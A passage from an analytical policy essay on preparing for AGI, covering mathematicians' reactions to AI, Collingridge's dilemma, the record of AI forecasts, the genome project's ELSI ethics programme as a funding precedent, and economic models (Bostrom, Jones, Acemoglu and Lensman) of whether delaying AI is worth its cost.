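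Many of them were using AI anyway. More than half of those who used it for research did not enjoy it, yet over 60 per cent paid for it themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on OpenAI's most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and DeepTech attributes such spending mainly to fear of falling behind. This looks like the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe in scientific research, where competition turns productivity gains into an arms race.

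These percentages may not hold for young mathematicians in general. People passed the questionnaire to one another, so the sample is not random, and those worried about AI had more reason to fill it in. The answers are also about expectations, and some people who expect to leave will stay. DeepTech presents the main result as a fall in people's willingness to continue, but *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the question, which is about the probability of continuing. Someone who loves mathematics but expects to find no job would also report a lower probability.

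Still, roughly 185 people at the start of their careers thought their prospects had worsened, and they answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The true share is uncertain, but universities cannot attribute this result to a few anxious students in one department.

#### The dispute over credit and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration about how AI companies were treating mathematics. Tao (2026) writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussions. He regretted that there had been no time for the wider consultation that went into the earlier Leiden Declaration. More than 7,000 people had signed the new declaration by 18 September.

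The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it. 刘 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”*, reports their complaint that companies announce results in a hurry, without isolating the new ideas or citing the earlier work they build on, which raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. The medallists also worry that students, who work on problems partly to develop the abilities that research requires, may not develop them if they can simply ask for the answer.

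Other mathematicians disputed parts of this. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. He saw nothing new in needing a whole community to interpret a proof, since some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the medallists about the companies but thought that mathematicians themselves had neglected students and ideas for years. He also noted that the medallists had rushed out their own statement while criticising the companies for rushed announcements.

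Pachter's second point is a little unkind, but it illustrates the difficulty. The medallists could either consult the profession properly or respond while the matter was urgent, and they chose to respond quickly. A declaration also doesn't change any rules. Someone still has to decide how a paper should credit an AI system and the people whose work it used, and what a young mathematician must do to get a job if a machine can produce a decent theorem within an hour.

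Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up what they call the "ownership culture", in which careers depend on publications and on being first. Hiring committees would rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and collaborative work, and graduate students would take more oral examinations. Etingof and Gerovitch think the profession would have to adapt even if AI stopped improving today.

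An individual department could introduce oral examinations fairly soon. Hiring is harder to reform because students apply for jobs all over the world. A student who spends a year explaining AI proofs instead of publishing new ones is taking a risk unless other universities have also changed their hiring criteria. The same need for agreement delayed the compensation laws.

So only parts of mathematics adapted slowly. Individuals bought subscriptions, volunteers checked an enormous proof and prominent mathematicians organised a protest, all very quickly. Credit, hiring, training and the work of understanding the results were slower.

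Mathematics is also unusually exposed to AI. It has no safety regulator, new theorems don't require factories, and a computer can check the answer. Almost none of the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to it, so it would be a mistake to expect medicine or construction to change as quickly.

### Which institutions lag

The evidence supports a lag only where AI can affect an institution's work before the institution agrees to it. A drug company has to wait for the regulator, so a slow regulator holds the technology back. AI companies did not have to wait for Congress, and people can prove theorems with AI without a hiring committee's permission. In the last two cases, the technology advances while the institution is still deciding, so premise 1 is true.

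This partly reconciles Amodei with Narayanan and Kapoor. Amodei is thinking mainly of legislators, who had no say over the release of new models, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw many of their examples from places such as hospitals, which can refuse to use AI until they trust it. But even if a hospital rejects a diagnostic system, its patients can still ask a chatbot at home. Conversely, the testing law Amodei proposes would make developers wait for approval, so a slow government would delay AI instead of trailing behind it.

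This narrower premise is enough to support the funding claim, because a study could identify which institutions AI can bypass and what they need to change first. The ordering claim needs more support, because slowing AI down helps only if those institutions use the extra time. American states had decades to pass compensation laws and a foreign model to copy, but most waited until the 1910s. Supporters of a delay would need to explain why institutions would act sooner this time.

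## Can the effects of AGI be studied in advance, and who pays for the study?

A study of AGI is worth paying for only if people can learn something useful from it before AGI exists. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, gave a well-known reason to doubt that this is possible. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but its council could not have known how traffic would affect it. By 1960 the council knew, but many residents had bought houses they could reach only by car.

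Collingridge's argument assumes that ignorance of a technology's effects comes first and expensive commitments come later. With AGI, both may come at once. Nobody has seen its effects, yet companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and their investors will resist any rule that leaves the buildings idle. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions Collingridge's assumption about timing, along with two others about knowledge and about who has the power to act.

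Collingridge proposed ways round his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite it often overlook them. He advised societies to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, and to manage how entrenched a technology becomes. A system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one with a few huge units and expensive, specialised equipment, and AI seems closer to the second kind.

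A tax office can follow his advice without predicting AGI. It can see that it would be in trouble if its only AI supplier failed, and that it should keep a second supplier and some staff who can do the work by hand. Genus and Stirling suggest that knowledge of similar decisions about other technologies may be enough to avoid big mistakes. A study can therefore be useful without predicting AGI's effects, if it identifies the decisions that would be hard to reverse.

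### How well people have foreseen AI

Past AI forecasts are a direct test of how much people can know in advance. Todd's own forecasts, which he includes in his scoring, were better than most but still far too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years before that.

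Some forecasts for the nearer future were much better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. Forecasters were fairly close on most other tests, but they underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Short-range forecasts can also be far off. Todd's forecast for the following year looked only 16 months ahead and missed by more than 60 points.

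People also overestimated how much they knew. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, many of the ranges were so narrow that at most half the respondents could be right, whatever the result.

Economic forecasts matter more for planning how society will adapt, and they have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Most expected people to use AI in 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. But someone who forecasts little change every year will be right until a large change comes, which is when an accurate forecast matters most.

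This record is a good reason to tie plans to what AI can do instead of to dates. A scheme to retrain paralegals will still work if the forecast is wrong, provided it starts once AI can reliably do most of their work, but it may not if it is set to start in 2032. Someone then has to monitor what AI can do. Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which they call a relatively modest measure that might bring disproportionate benefits.

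### Scenarios, models and trials

A scenario exercise describes a possible future in enough detail to show who would have to decide what, and when. The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence argued in a May 2026 briefing that policymakers should focus on preparing instead of predicting. It recommended scenario planning and "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whichever future arrives. Setting up an office to collect reports of AI accidents is probably one of these, since it would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2050.

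Some scenarios also turn out to be good forecasts. *AI 2027* describes an especially fast route to AGI, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as it described. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This record is some reason to take the rest of the scenario seriously, but it is weak evidence that the scenario is right about how governments and voters will behave.

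A scenario can include only what its writers think of. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. To show how disorienting this would be, they imagine the intellectual progress of the century after 1925 happening by 1935. They think people could have prepared in some ways, but could not have foreseen many of the main challenges even if they had tried hard. A committee in 1925 might have planned for more cars and aeroplanes, but could hardly have planned for genetic testing, because nobody yet knew the structure of DNA.

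Economists and other social scientists use models to work out what follows from stated assumptions. Some of these models concern when to adopt a risky technology, which bears on whether delay is worthwhile. At a 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Morgan MacInnes argued from history that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens can keep their welfare under certain conditions, for instance when only two states compete. Neither argument can be used to predict what will happen after AGI, but the exchange gives people writing roadmaps a specific question to study, namely how the number of competing states affects the pressure on each.

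Models are much less reliable for predicting numbers in the distant future, because small errors compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing effectively available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), then round down from 11.25. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. If the true rate were fivefold, the increase would be 125-fold, and if it were twentyfold, 8,000-fold. They warn that under such growth the median forecast may not be very informative for decisions, and add that predicting the effect on jobs requires further assumptions.

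Those assumptions have to cover who owns the AI and how the gains are taxed. Technological progress raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. At that rate, a century of progress multiplies average incomes by about 2.7, though the gains take time to spread. But if a few people own most of the AI, the average could rise that much while most people gain little. A finance ministry can use a model to see how the outcome varies with ownership and taxes, but not to predict which taxes a parliament will pass.

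Field trials produce stronger evidence because they use real systems and real people. For example, a law firm could give an AI tool that reviews contracts to a random half of its teams and compare them with the other half for a year. The firm could then see whether the tool saves time, whether partners stop checking its output, and whether trainees learn less.

The firm would not learn what happens when every firm buys the tool. A single firm that stops training juniors can hire experienced lawyers from its rivals, so the trial might look like a complete success. The shortage of senior lawyers described earlier would appear only once most firms had stopped training juniors. Researchers could partly test for this by running a trial across a whole city or profession, at much greater expense.

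By the end of a year-long trial, the firm would probably also have replaced the tool being tested. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. But findings about people should last longer than findings about software. If partners stop checking a tool that is usually right, they will probably not check its more reliable successor either.

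### Learning by gradual release

In 2023 OpenAI argued that the best way to prepare for AGI was to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. It said planning without that experience was very difficult because, as in any new field, "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". OpenAI argued that gradual release would let people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks while the stakes were fairly low. It would also give governments time to regulate and economies time to adapt, so no one would have to get everything right on the first attempt.

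Releasing a system reveals effects that a trial would miss, because millions of people use it in ways nobody planned, as happened with AI companions. Release also eventually reveals economy-wide effects, such as the shortage of senior lawyers.

But everyone becomes a test subject, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. If teenagers become lonelier after a chatbot's release, researchers will struggle to tell how much of the change the chatbot caused. Collingridge's problem also applies, because customers and businesses come to depend on each product after its release, which makes it harder to withdraw. OpenAI sells these products, so it has an interest in believing that selling them is the safest course. Its argument could still be right, but a government should not rely on the company alone to draw lessons from its releases.

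Learning from gradual release also takes time, and OpenAI itself expected that even if the transition to AGI began slowly, its final stages would be quick, because AGI might speed up its own development. Society would then learn the least from gradual release during those final stages, when it most needed to learn.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because release was helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It gave no test for deciding when the balance had shifted. Although OpenAI is the company people most associate with moving fast, it also wrote that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if solving technical problems didn't require the extra time. This position is close to the ordering claim.

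### Could a superintelligence do the study instead?

Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think all of these studies are a waste of effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection and answer it. The objection is that people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later, because a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence will take over, whatever anyone has planned for schools or courts, and an aligned one can solve the other problems for us.

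They accept that this is sometimes correct. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand is useful only until then. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, but want a few people to develop expertise in it. They think a problem cannot wait if it arises, or the opportunity to solve it disappears, before superintelligence is available to help.

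A seizure of power is their clearest case of a problem that may arise early. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to take control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control the later, more powerful systems, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power.

Opportunities can disappear early, partly because early rules tend to last. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Another reason is that treaties, new institutions and human education take years, and a superintelligence might not speed them up much. For example, a politician who has never thought about AI will still need time to understand its advice.

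Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with all the power that superintelligence brings. China could instead guarantee the United States 20 per cent of that power. The expected share is the same, but a cautious government would prefer the guarantee, since getting nothing would be disastrous and having everything is not five times as good as having a fifth. China could make a similar calculation about its own chances.

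The test can separate the problems in a roadmap that need work now from those that can wait. Training junior lawyers cannot wait, because they take years to become senior lawyers. Unemployment insurance cannot wait either if AI starts replacing workers before AI can run a welfare system. Detailed safety rules for machines that only a superintelligence could design can probably wait.

Applying the test requires guessing the order of events, and the forecasting record is not reassuring. People lose some research money if they study a problem that a superintelligence would later have solved, but they may have no second chance if they neglect one that could not wait. This favours studying doubtful cases now, as long as the research costs little compared with the harm the problem could cause.

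A more modest and more plausible version of the objection is that AI research assistants are getting better and cheaper every year, so a ministry might get the same analysis for a fraction of the price if it waited until 2028. That seems right for literature reviews and simulations, but it is wrong for collecting data, because nobody in 2030 will be able to observe how trainee lawyers learned in 2026. Researchers should therefore start by recording how people work and learn before AI changes it further.

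American states had enough ideas for compensation laws but not enough agreement. A superintelligence might draft an excellent law in a second, but its advice might not help much with that kind of problem, and a commission's report might not either. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that officials may ignore good advice from AI because of purchasing rules, privacy concerns or distrust, and they want people to start removing these obstacles now. A study of AGI should also examine why governments fail to act on what they already know.

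### The genome project's ethics programme

The best precedent for funding such a study is the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson was its first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In response to a reporter's question at a press conference in October 1988, he announced on the spot that he would spend part of the budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications, soon known as ELSI. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, puts the share at 3 to 5 per cent.

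Juengst, who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, recalls that the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised and sceptical as the researchers. When Watson told the heads of the NIH institutes that the cat was already out of the bag, one senior official answered, "Why put the cat on TV?" The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, contributed 3 per cent of its genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing.

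The NIH share reached 5 per cent in 1991, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993. The sums were small relative to the cost of the whole project, which the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) expected to be about $3 billion over 15 years. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the two agencies had spent about $76 million on ELSI by the end of the 1999 financial year. Even so, according to *Adapt or perish?*, the programme made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Other countries copied the idea. The Dutch government reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and some Norwegian programmes set aside 2 to 5 per cent.

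#### What the money produced

Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI researchers with thousands of publications and with better consent forms for people who donate DNA for research. They also count the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 among the programme's results. In 1996, after an ELSI task force made recommendations on insurance, Congress stopped health insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition when the person was not ill. ELSI findings also contributed to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision that companies could not patent naturally occurring human DNA.

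The programme was one influence among many, so it is hard to say how much of this would have happened without it. Dolan and colleagues also work in the field they are assessing, and two of them direct a centre that the programme funds. But they claim that before ELSI almost nobody had written about how to anticipate a technology's social effects, which seems important. The programme paid for people to become experts, and governments could consult them when the problems arrived.

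Early study gave lawmakers a head start that they only partly used, and the results often came slowly. A workshop in January 1991 made discrimination by employers and insurers one of its priorities. Congress passed the main law against it 17 years later, when the genome had been public for five years.

#### Why it had little hold on policy

Critics complained from the beginning that ELSI could not make policy. It mostly funded academics, whose books and articles rarely made recommendations. A 2005 report by the programme's advisers found that, as a government grant programme, it could not by law develop specific policy proposals or present them effectively to Congress. Dolan and colleagues think agencies outside the NIH should make science policy, and funders should state clearly who is responsible for turning research into proposals.

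The programme had a more active arm for a while, a working group with task forces on insurance and privacy. In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused Collins of interference. Collins replied that the group could speak freely but was not an independent commission. After an outside review recommended replacing the group, the remaining members resigned too. Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly took over from Andrews, thought it was absurd to give 95 per cent of the funding to the science and 5 per cent to its social consequences, and raised the possibility of an even split.

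Watson may never have wanted the programme to have much influence. According to Andrews, he said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying that ELSI "kept us from being attacked". Even if he was partly joking, a funder with such motives would have reason to pay for research but little reason to act on it.

Juengst defends the programme. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and academics chose their own topics, so the genome project had little control over what they wrote. Some of them criticised the project itself. One geneticist said he had seen no other federal science programme "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst thinks a community of independent experts can influence policy more flexibly than an official commission, and the later laws are some evidence for his view.

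But he concedes that the programme could not sponsor a discussion of whether the genome project was a good use of public money. Two of the programme's early grant holders, George Annas and Sherman Elias, said that perhaps the most important question was whether the project should go ahead at that time. They also thought the project was the wrong body to pay for an answer.

This limits how far the precedent supports planning first. ELSI shows that a government can fund a serious study of a technology's effects while scientists are still developing it. But it doesn't support the claim that the study should come before the technology, because ELSI ran alongside the science and never delayed it. Its researchers were least able to ask whether the science should wait. A similar programme run by AI companies would probably have the same gap.

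### What a share of AI spending would buy

AI companies have far more money than the genome project had. Five companies expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*: Amazon $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. The money goes on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, some of which has uses besides AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves out SpaceX and puts the total for the other four at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion of that between July and September.

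Government and foundation spending on research into AI's social effects is much harder to add up, because the money is scattered over universities, charities and public bodies that use different labels. No reliable total seems to exist. In *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries*, Brooke Smith of the Kavli Foundation, which funds basic science, says that most philanthropy in this area supports beneficial uses of AI or tries to reduce its dangers, and that both kinds are largely reactive. Her foundation has paid for two centres, at Berkeley and Cambridge, where scientists and the public can discuss the implications of discoveries earlier. AI is only part of the centres' work.

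The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who convened the 2025 workshop on life after AGI, thinks the field has barely started. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that holding the workshop would suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation. Duvenaud wants to build this field, so he has a reason to stress how little of it exists. But the workshop's programme supports his view, because most of the talks, including the one on planning for AI's economic impact, lasted between five and eight minutes.

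The best-known proposal for AI is far more ambitious than ELSI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, calls for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their budgets to assessing and reducing risks, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. The Decoder reports that an earlier version applied the share to AI research and development budgets and said it was for safety and ethical use. Because that purpose includes technical work, such as making models behave as intended, comparing the third directly with ELSI's 5 per cent, which paid only for research on implications, is misleading.

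People sometimes suggest giving AI its own ELSI share. How much money that means depends almost entirely on the base:

| Base | Size | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five companies, 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | up to $828 billion | $24.8 billion | $41.4 billion |
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | $21.6–22.2 billion | $36–37 billion |
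| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 (Todd) | $100 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Each $1 billion of public money for AI research | $1 billion | $30 million | $50 million |

The bottom row is the closest match to the original, because ELSI received a share of a public research budget. The capital spending in the top row is a poor match because it goes largely to buildings and chips, and a study of how courts should adapt doesn't become more expensive when chips do. Three per cent of that spending would be over 1,000 times ELSI's 2021 budget of $23 million, far more than the available qualified researchers could spend well.

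It would be more sensible to decide what work is needed and then ask what it costs. If a country employed 1,000 full-time researchers on the effects of advanced AI, at $250,000 each a year including data and support, it would spend $250 million a year. That is 0.03 per cent of the five companies' capital spending and 0.25 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These numbers are only illustrative, and large field trials would add to the total, but cost would still be a weak reason not to do a serious study.

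Who controls the money matters more than the exact share. A government could tax AI companies and give the proceeds to an independent body, whose researchers would be free to recommend that the companies slow down. That body would also need a named office responsible for turning its findings into draft rules, which ELSI lacked. Foundations could start sooner than a government, but they can't require ministries to respond to their reports.

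Such a programme can begin quickly, as ELSI did. By September 1991, less than three years after Watson's press conference, it had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. But it spent only $1.57 million in its first full budget year, and training a generation of experts took much longer. A new programme that grew at the same pace would still be recruiting when AGI arrived, if Hassabis is right that it will arrive in 2028 or 2029.

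## Is delay worth its cost?

Slowing AI development would give researchers, lawmakers and schools more time to prepare, but everyone would also wait longer for any benefits of AGI. The ordering claim therefore depends on premise 3, that the time gained is worth the benefits delayed. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. The modeller has to supply an estimate of how dangerous AGI is, but can then use the model to work out which estimates affect the result most and how much preparation would have to achieve to justify the delay.

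### A break-even calculation

A simple illustration shows the basic trade-off. Suppose people care about a fixed period, such as the next 50 years. Let V be the years of AGI benefits they would get in that period without a delay, T the length of the delay in years, and p the chance of a catastrophe that forfeits all the benefits. Delay pays if

(1 − p after delay) × (V − T) > (1 − p now) × V

If V is 50 years and the risk of catastrophe is now 10 per cent, people can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 years of benefits without a delay. A delay of two years (T = 2) leaves 48 years, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises above 45/48, or 93.75 per cent. Preparation must therefore bring the risk below 6.25 per cent.

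The answer changes a lot with V and T. Starting from a 10 per cent risk, preparation must bring it below these levels:

| Years of benefits (V) | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | cannot pay | cannot pay |
| 50 | 8.2% | 6.25% | cannot pay |
| 100 | 9.1% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Preparation can at most eliminate the risk, so a delay can be worthwhile only if it is shorter than the present risk multiplied by V. If V is 50 years, the limit is five years for a 10 per cent risk and six months for a 1 per cent risk. Someone who cares about many future generations has a very large V, and can accept a long delay for a small gain in safety.

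The formula counts only the catastrophes that preparation prevents, but much of integration aims to get more benefit from AI that works. Even with the risk unchanged at 10 per cent, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if preparation made each of the remaining 48 years about 4.2 per cent better, for instance because more people shared in the gains. But only improvements that needed the extra time count in favour of delay, not reforms a government could have made without slowing AI.

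### What waiting costs people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so some of the people who die during a delay might have been saved.

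He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that success would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives them an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would end ageing. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

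The ordering claim asks for a delay, so his model of when to launch is more relevant. It has four inputs:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105.

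The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. This amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and launching immediately if it is already lower. When safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, that threshold is about 18.6 per cent. People who start with a 50 per cent risk should then wait 9.4 years, those who start with 20 per cent should wait eight months, and those who start with 10 per cent shouldn't wait at all. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, the threshold is only 3.4 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk justifies waiting about 19 months.

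These waits depend on how much people value the future. If they discount later years by 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less.

Bostrom also thinks safety work will go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20 per cent, and safety work reduces it by 10 per cent a year until then. The best pause once AGI arrives is less than four months.

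Bostrom's argument about timing is a serious challenge to the ordering claim, which puts the delay before AGI. It is fairly convincing for alignment research but much less so for courts and schools, which need years to prepare, far longer than a four-month pause. Someone who accepts his timing therefore has a good reason to start social preparation now, but little reason to slow the research.

#### Who counts, and who pays

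In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is a little harsh, since Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he adds in a note at the top of the online version that other important factors would have to be considered.

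Future generations are the largest omission. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they reduced the risk to its survival. But counting future people does not always rule out accepting some risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which matters if a few executives make the decision.

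The deaths during a delay are a real moral loss, but counting all 62 million a year is too high for most forecasts of what AGI could do, because only the deaths it would eventually have prevented should count. If AGI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths. Slow drug approval doesn't reduce this number, because a year's delay also pushes every later cure back by a year.

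Delay also harms some people more than others. Many 85-year-olds would die during a five-year delay that a healthy 25-year-old would probably survive. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AGI sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier date. Some old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, although he points out that young people also love their grandparents. Anyone who asks for a delay is asking some people to die waiting so that others will be safer, and should be able to explain how the delay would improve safety.

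### How much risk is extra income worth?

Many people expect AGI to bring them wealth more than immortality. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction that wealth would justify. In his first model, g is how fast AI makes consumption grow, δ is the yearly chance that using AI ends humanity, and v is the value people put on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, he divides the value of a year of life, about $250,000, by a year's consumption, about $40,000, to get a v of roughly 6.

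Using AI for another year is worth it as long as δ × v is less than g. People should therefore stop when

v = g/δ

With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so people keep using AI until v rises from 6 to 10. This happens as they get richer, because another thousand dollars matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much.

How quickly v rises depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and people stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead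 of 1, g/δ would be 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so people would never start.

Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 per cent, so the main lesson is how much the answer depends on γ. He finds the same pattern in a second model, in which society faces a single risk of extinction at the start and then enjoys growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2. The largest risk worth taking is:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
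|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives raise it much more, because they are measured in the same units as the risk. This explains most of the difference between Jones and Bostrom. A person who thinks AGI will mainly provide cheaper goods should accept very little risk, while one who expects it to double human lifespans can reasonably accept far more.

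Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his table allows. His models cover whether to use AI but not when, though he notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended *‘The AI Dilemma’* to include the option of a pause, and after a later correction to the code, the results included cases in which some pause is best.

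### Learning before it is too late to turn back

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat AGI as something society adopts all at once, but different industries could adopt it at different times. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can move from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. The paper's example is schools that cannot get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

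If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

The symbols mean the following:

- O and N are the output of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates g₀ and g₁.
- μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming.
- λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming.
- η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
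- D is the damage the disaster would do in that sector each year, as a multiple of N.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Dividing by ρ minus a growth rate turns a growing yearly amount into its total value today.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

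Gradual adoption is best because μ falls with every year that passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, while dangerous ones should wait until people are more confident.

The formula also shows why a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 per cent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the expected damage is divided by 0.014, which multiplies it by about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth it is divided by 0.002, which multiplies it by 500. A more capable technology does more harm when things go wrong, and the sector is stuck with that harm as it grows. A short delay loses only a small part of the very large future gains. In the example, full adoption should take about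 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one.

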